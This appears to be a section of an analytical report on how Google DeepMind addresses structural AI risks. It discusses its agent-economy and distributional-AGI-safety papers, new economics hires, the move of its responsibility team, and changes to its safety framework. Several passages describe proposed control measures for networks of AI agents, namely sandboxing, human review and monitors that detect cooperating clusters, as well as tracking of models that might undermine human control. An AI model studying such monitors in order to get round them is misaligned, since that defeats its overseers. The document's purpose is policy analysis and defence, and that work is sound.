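Google DeepMind's researchers have gone further than its framework. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025) considers what could happen if AI agents trade with one another faster than people can follow. It calls such a market a "sandbox economy" and uses "permeability" to mean how much events inside it affect the ordinary economy. Its warning example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed, apparently because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to people who had never used an agent.

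Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people deliberately design something else. They call permeability a collective property, which changes only if many participants coordinate, so no company could prevent this outcome by itself. That fits the 2025 paper's first definition of structural risk almost exactly.

They also consider inequality, which is on the 2025 paper's list. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat. One might give way in return for credit to spend on something its user cares about more. This could work well for both users if the assistants were equally capable. But early studies suggest that stronger assistants negotiate better deals, and assistants could negotiate far more often than people do. Many small advantages would then add up for whoever could afford the better assistant.

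They discuss remedies including auctions that allocate resources fairly, a separate currency to keep agents' trading partly apart from ordinary money, and digital credentials that help agents decide whom to trust. A developer could build some of these tools, but they would do little good unless other companies adopted them and regulators supervised the exchange between the two kinds of money.

A second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), is more directly about safety. It argues that AGI may first appear as a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. For example, one agent could find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator wrote the financial report. Testing each agent separately would miss what the group could do.

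They propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. In the first layer, agents would operate apart from the open internet and the real financial system, and a person would check their output before it affected anything outside. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents could complete and look for stable clusters of closely cooperating agents, to find out whether a network had become generally intelligent. The layers would be robust together only if they failed for largely different reasons.

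Nobody has shown that this would work at scale. Companies also have a commercial reason to weaken the separation in the first layer, because they want agents that can shop, trade and book travel in the real world. *Virtual Agent Economies* concedes that a completely sealed market would be useless. In the later paper, Tomašev and colleagues also warn that the agent economy could grow faster than the safety measures around it if agents become very easy to deploy.

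The December paper is the strongest evidence against dismissal in the company's later conduct. It addresses something close to the case that Samuel Albanie had said the 2025 paper didn't explicitly handle, in which harm builds up across many actors. At least one core contributor to the 2025 paper, Sébastien Krier, also worked on the December paper, which proposes technical measures against harms between systems. But these are researchers' proposals and don't bind the company. The paper's introduction cites Shah and colleagues as an example of work on detecting dangerous capabilities, and doesn't present the new proposals as the "future work" that the 2025 paper had mentioned.

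### Economists and a relocated team

In the same month as the 2025 paper, Google DeepMind was advertising for a researcher to study the effects of AGI on society. The advert, quoted in 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*, covers economics, law, wellbeing, education and machine consciousness. Shah and colleagues list possible AI consciousness among the structural risks. The timing suggests that the company already planned to study some of these subjects when it published the exclusion, which is better evidence that they were only out of scope than work begun a year later would be.

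Storyboard18 reported in November 2025 that Google DeepMind was also seeking a Senior AI Economist to simulate economies after AGI. Business Today (2026) reported in January that the company was hiring a Chief AGI Economist in London, and Google DeepMind also advertised for a Director of AGI Economics. All three descriptions mention scarcity and the distribution of power and resources, and they are similar enough that they may describe one job whose title changed. According to Blockchain News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director*, which relied on posts on X, the company gave the director's job to Alex Imas in May 2026. He joined a team led by Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, to study labour markets, wealth and how institutions adapt.

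The argument about gradual disempowerment centers on who will hold power once the economy needs less human work. Kulveit had complained that AI companies were vague about this question, so appointing an economist to a senior post devoted to it is progress. But an economist's forecasts don't change an AI model, and someone who dismissed structural risks as non-technical could still approve of the appointment.

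Another team already studied one of the risks on the list, the effects of AI companions. Google DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, which has about 90 people, tests models for help with weapons of mass destruction and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. In August 2026, Google decided to move the team to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of Gemini's development.

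Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, disputed this. According to a Russian news report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) ("Google moves its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind"), she said the team would keep its work, size, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind. Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over its products. Both sides may prove partly right, since being closer to the policy staff could help the team's findings on chatbots reach governments, but that department also argues Google's case to those governments.

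The table compares the company's actions since April 2025.

| Date | Action | On the 2025 paper's list? | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Advertised for a "post-AGI" researcher | Yes, machine consciousness | No, research only |
| September 2025 | Published *Virtual Agent Economies* | Yes, inequality | No, research only |
| September 2025 | Added a manipulation level to the framework | Partly, misinformation that somebody spreads deliberately | Yes, but the company calls the level "exploratory" |
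| December 2025 | Published *Distributional AGI Safety* | Not directly, though it fits the paper's first definition | No, research only |
| March 2026 | Described its experiments on manipulation | Partly, as with the manipulation level | No, though the results can inform the framework |
| April 2026 | Named structural risks in the framework | No single risk | Yes, but the required safeguards target misuse and misalignment |
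| May 2026 | Reportedly hired a Director of AGI Economics | Yes, inequality | No, research only |
| August 2026 | Began moving the team that studies chatbots' psychological effects | Yes, AI companions | No, it changes who manages the work |

Even the binding entries are promises the company made to itself and can revise, although California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

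### What Google says about regulation

If governance is "equally if not more important" than technical work, as Shah and colleagues write, Google's attitude to regulation matters as much as its research. In the 2025 paper, they warn that premature regulation can "often backfire", and they cite the deregulation of airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. The example is weaker than it looks, because the United States gave up control of fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules.

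They make this argument about ordinary risks, not severe harm, but never say which group structural risks belong to. Anyone who thinks structural risks are mild and slow could use the passage to argue that governments should wait.

Google has been more supportive of regulation in some of its public statements. Legg told Axios in 2025 that AI can and should be regulated, and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to consider society-wide risks. Version 3.1 of the framework also says the company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious danger to public safety that the company has not brought under control.

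Google's most prominent steps in 2026 were voluntary. In September it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* (2026) adds that Google gave the American government early access to the model and planned to collect testers' comments before a general release. The day before Google announced the model, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joined other heads of AI companies at the White House to sign a voluntary agreement to watch for risks from their own systems.

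These steps could reduce misuse and misalignment, since testers may find a dangerous capability before the public can use it. They would do little about most structural risks, because a government won't learn from an early look at one model how many banks, employers and ministries will come to depend on models like it.

### An owner, a threshold and a plan

If a developer has left risks out of scope rather than dismissed them, it should be able to say who deals with them. Google DeepMind's framework says Google's other "responsibility and safety practices" address risks beyond its scope, but it doesn't name a team for structural risks. The short governance passage in version 3.1 says the company has clearly allocated responsibilities for carrying out the framework, but it doesn't say to whom.

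Several people could plausibly take on the job. Imas's research covers the economy, and King's team covers some effects on individual users. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he says he will work on "strategic and global AGI matters". That could include structural risks, but it could equally mean diplomacy or competition with other companies. None of these roles, as described, includes responsibility for reducing a particular structural risk.

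Neither version of the framework sets a threshold for a structural harm. Version 3.1 does remove one possible excuse for leaving such harms out. It introduces "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, so the company can include inequality, for example, without first deciding that it could significantly harm humanity. So far, the company has set these levels only for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might undermine human control, though it says it may add others.

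The closest Google DeepMind has come to a plan for structural risks is the set of defences in *Distributional AGI Safety*, but that paper covers only networks of agents and doesn't commit the company to building any of the defences. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework as its "most comprehensive approach yet" to severe risks from advanced models, though that version didn't mention structural risks.

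In both versions, the company promises to keep looking for other areas in which its models could cause severe harm. This partly meets the duty to watch for change, but it isn't tied to any sign that a structural risk has become more urgent. The company has also weakened its promise to revisit the framework. In version 3.0, it said it would *update* the document at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it says only that it will *review* the document, which doesn't require any changes.
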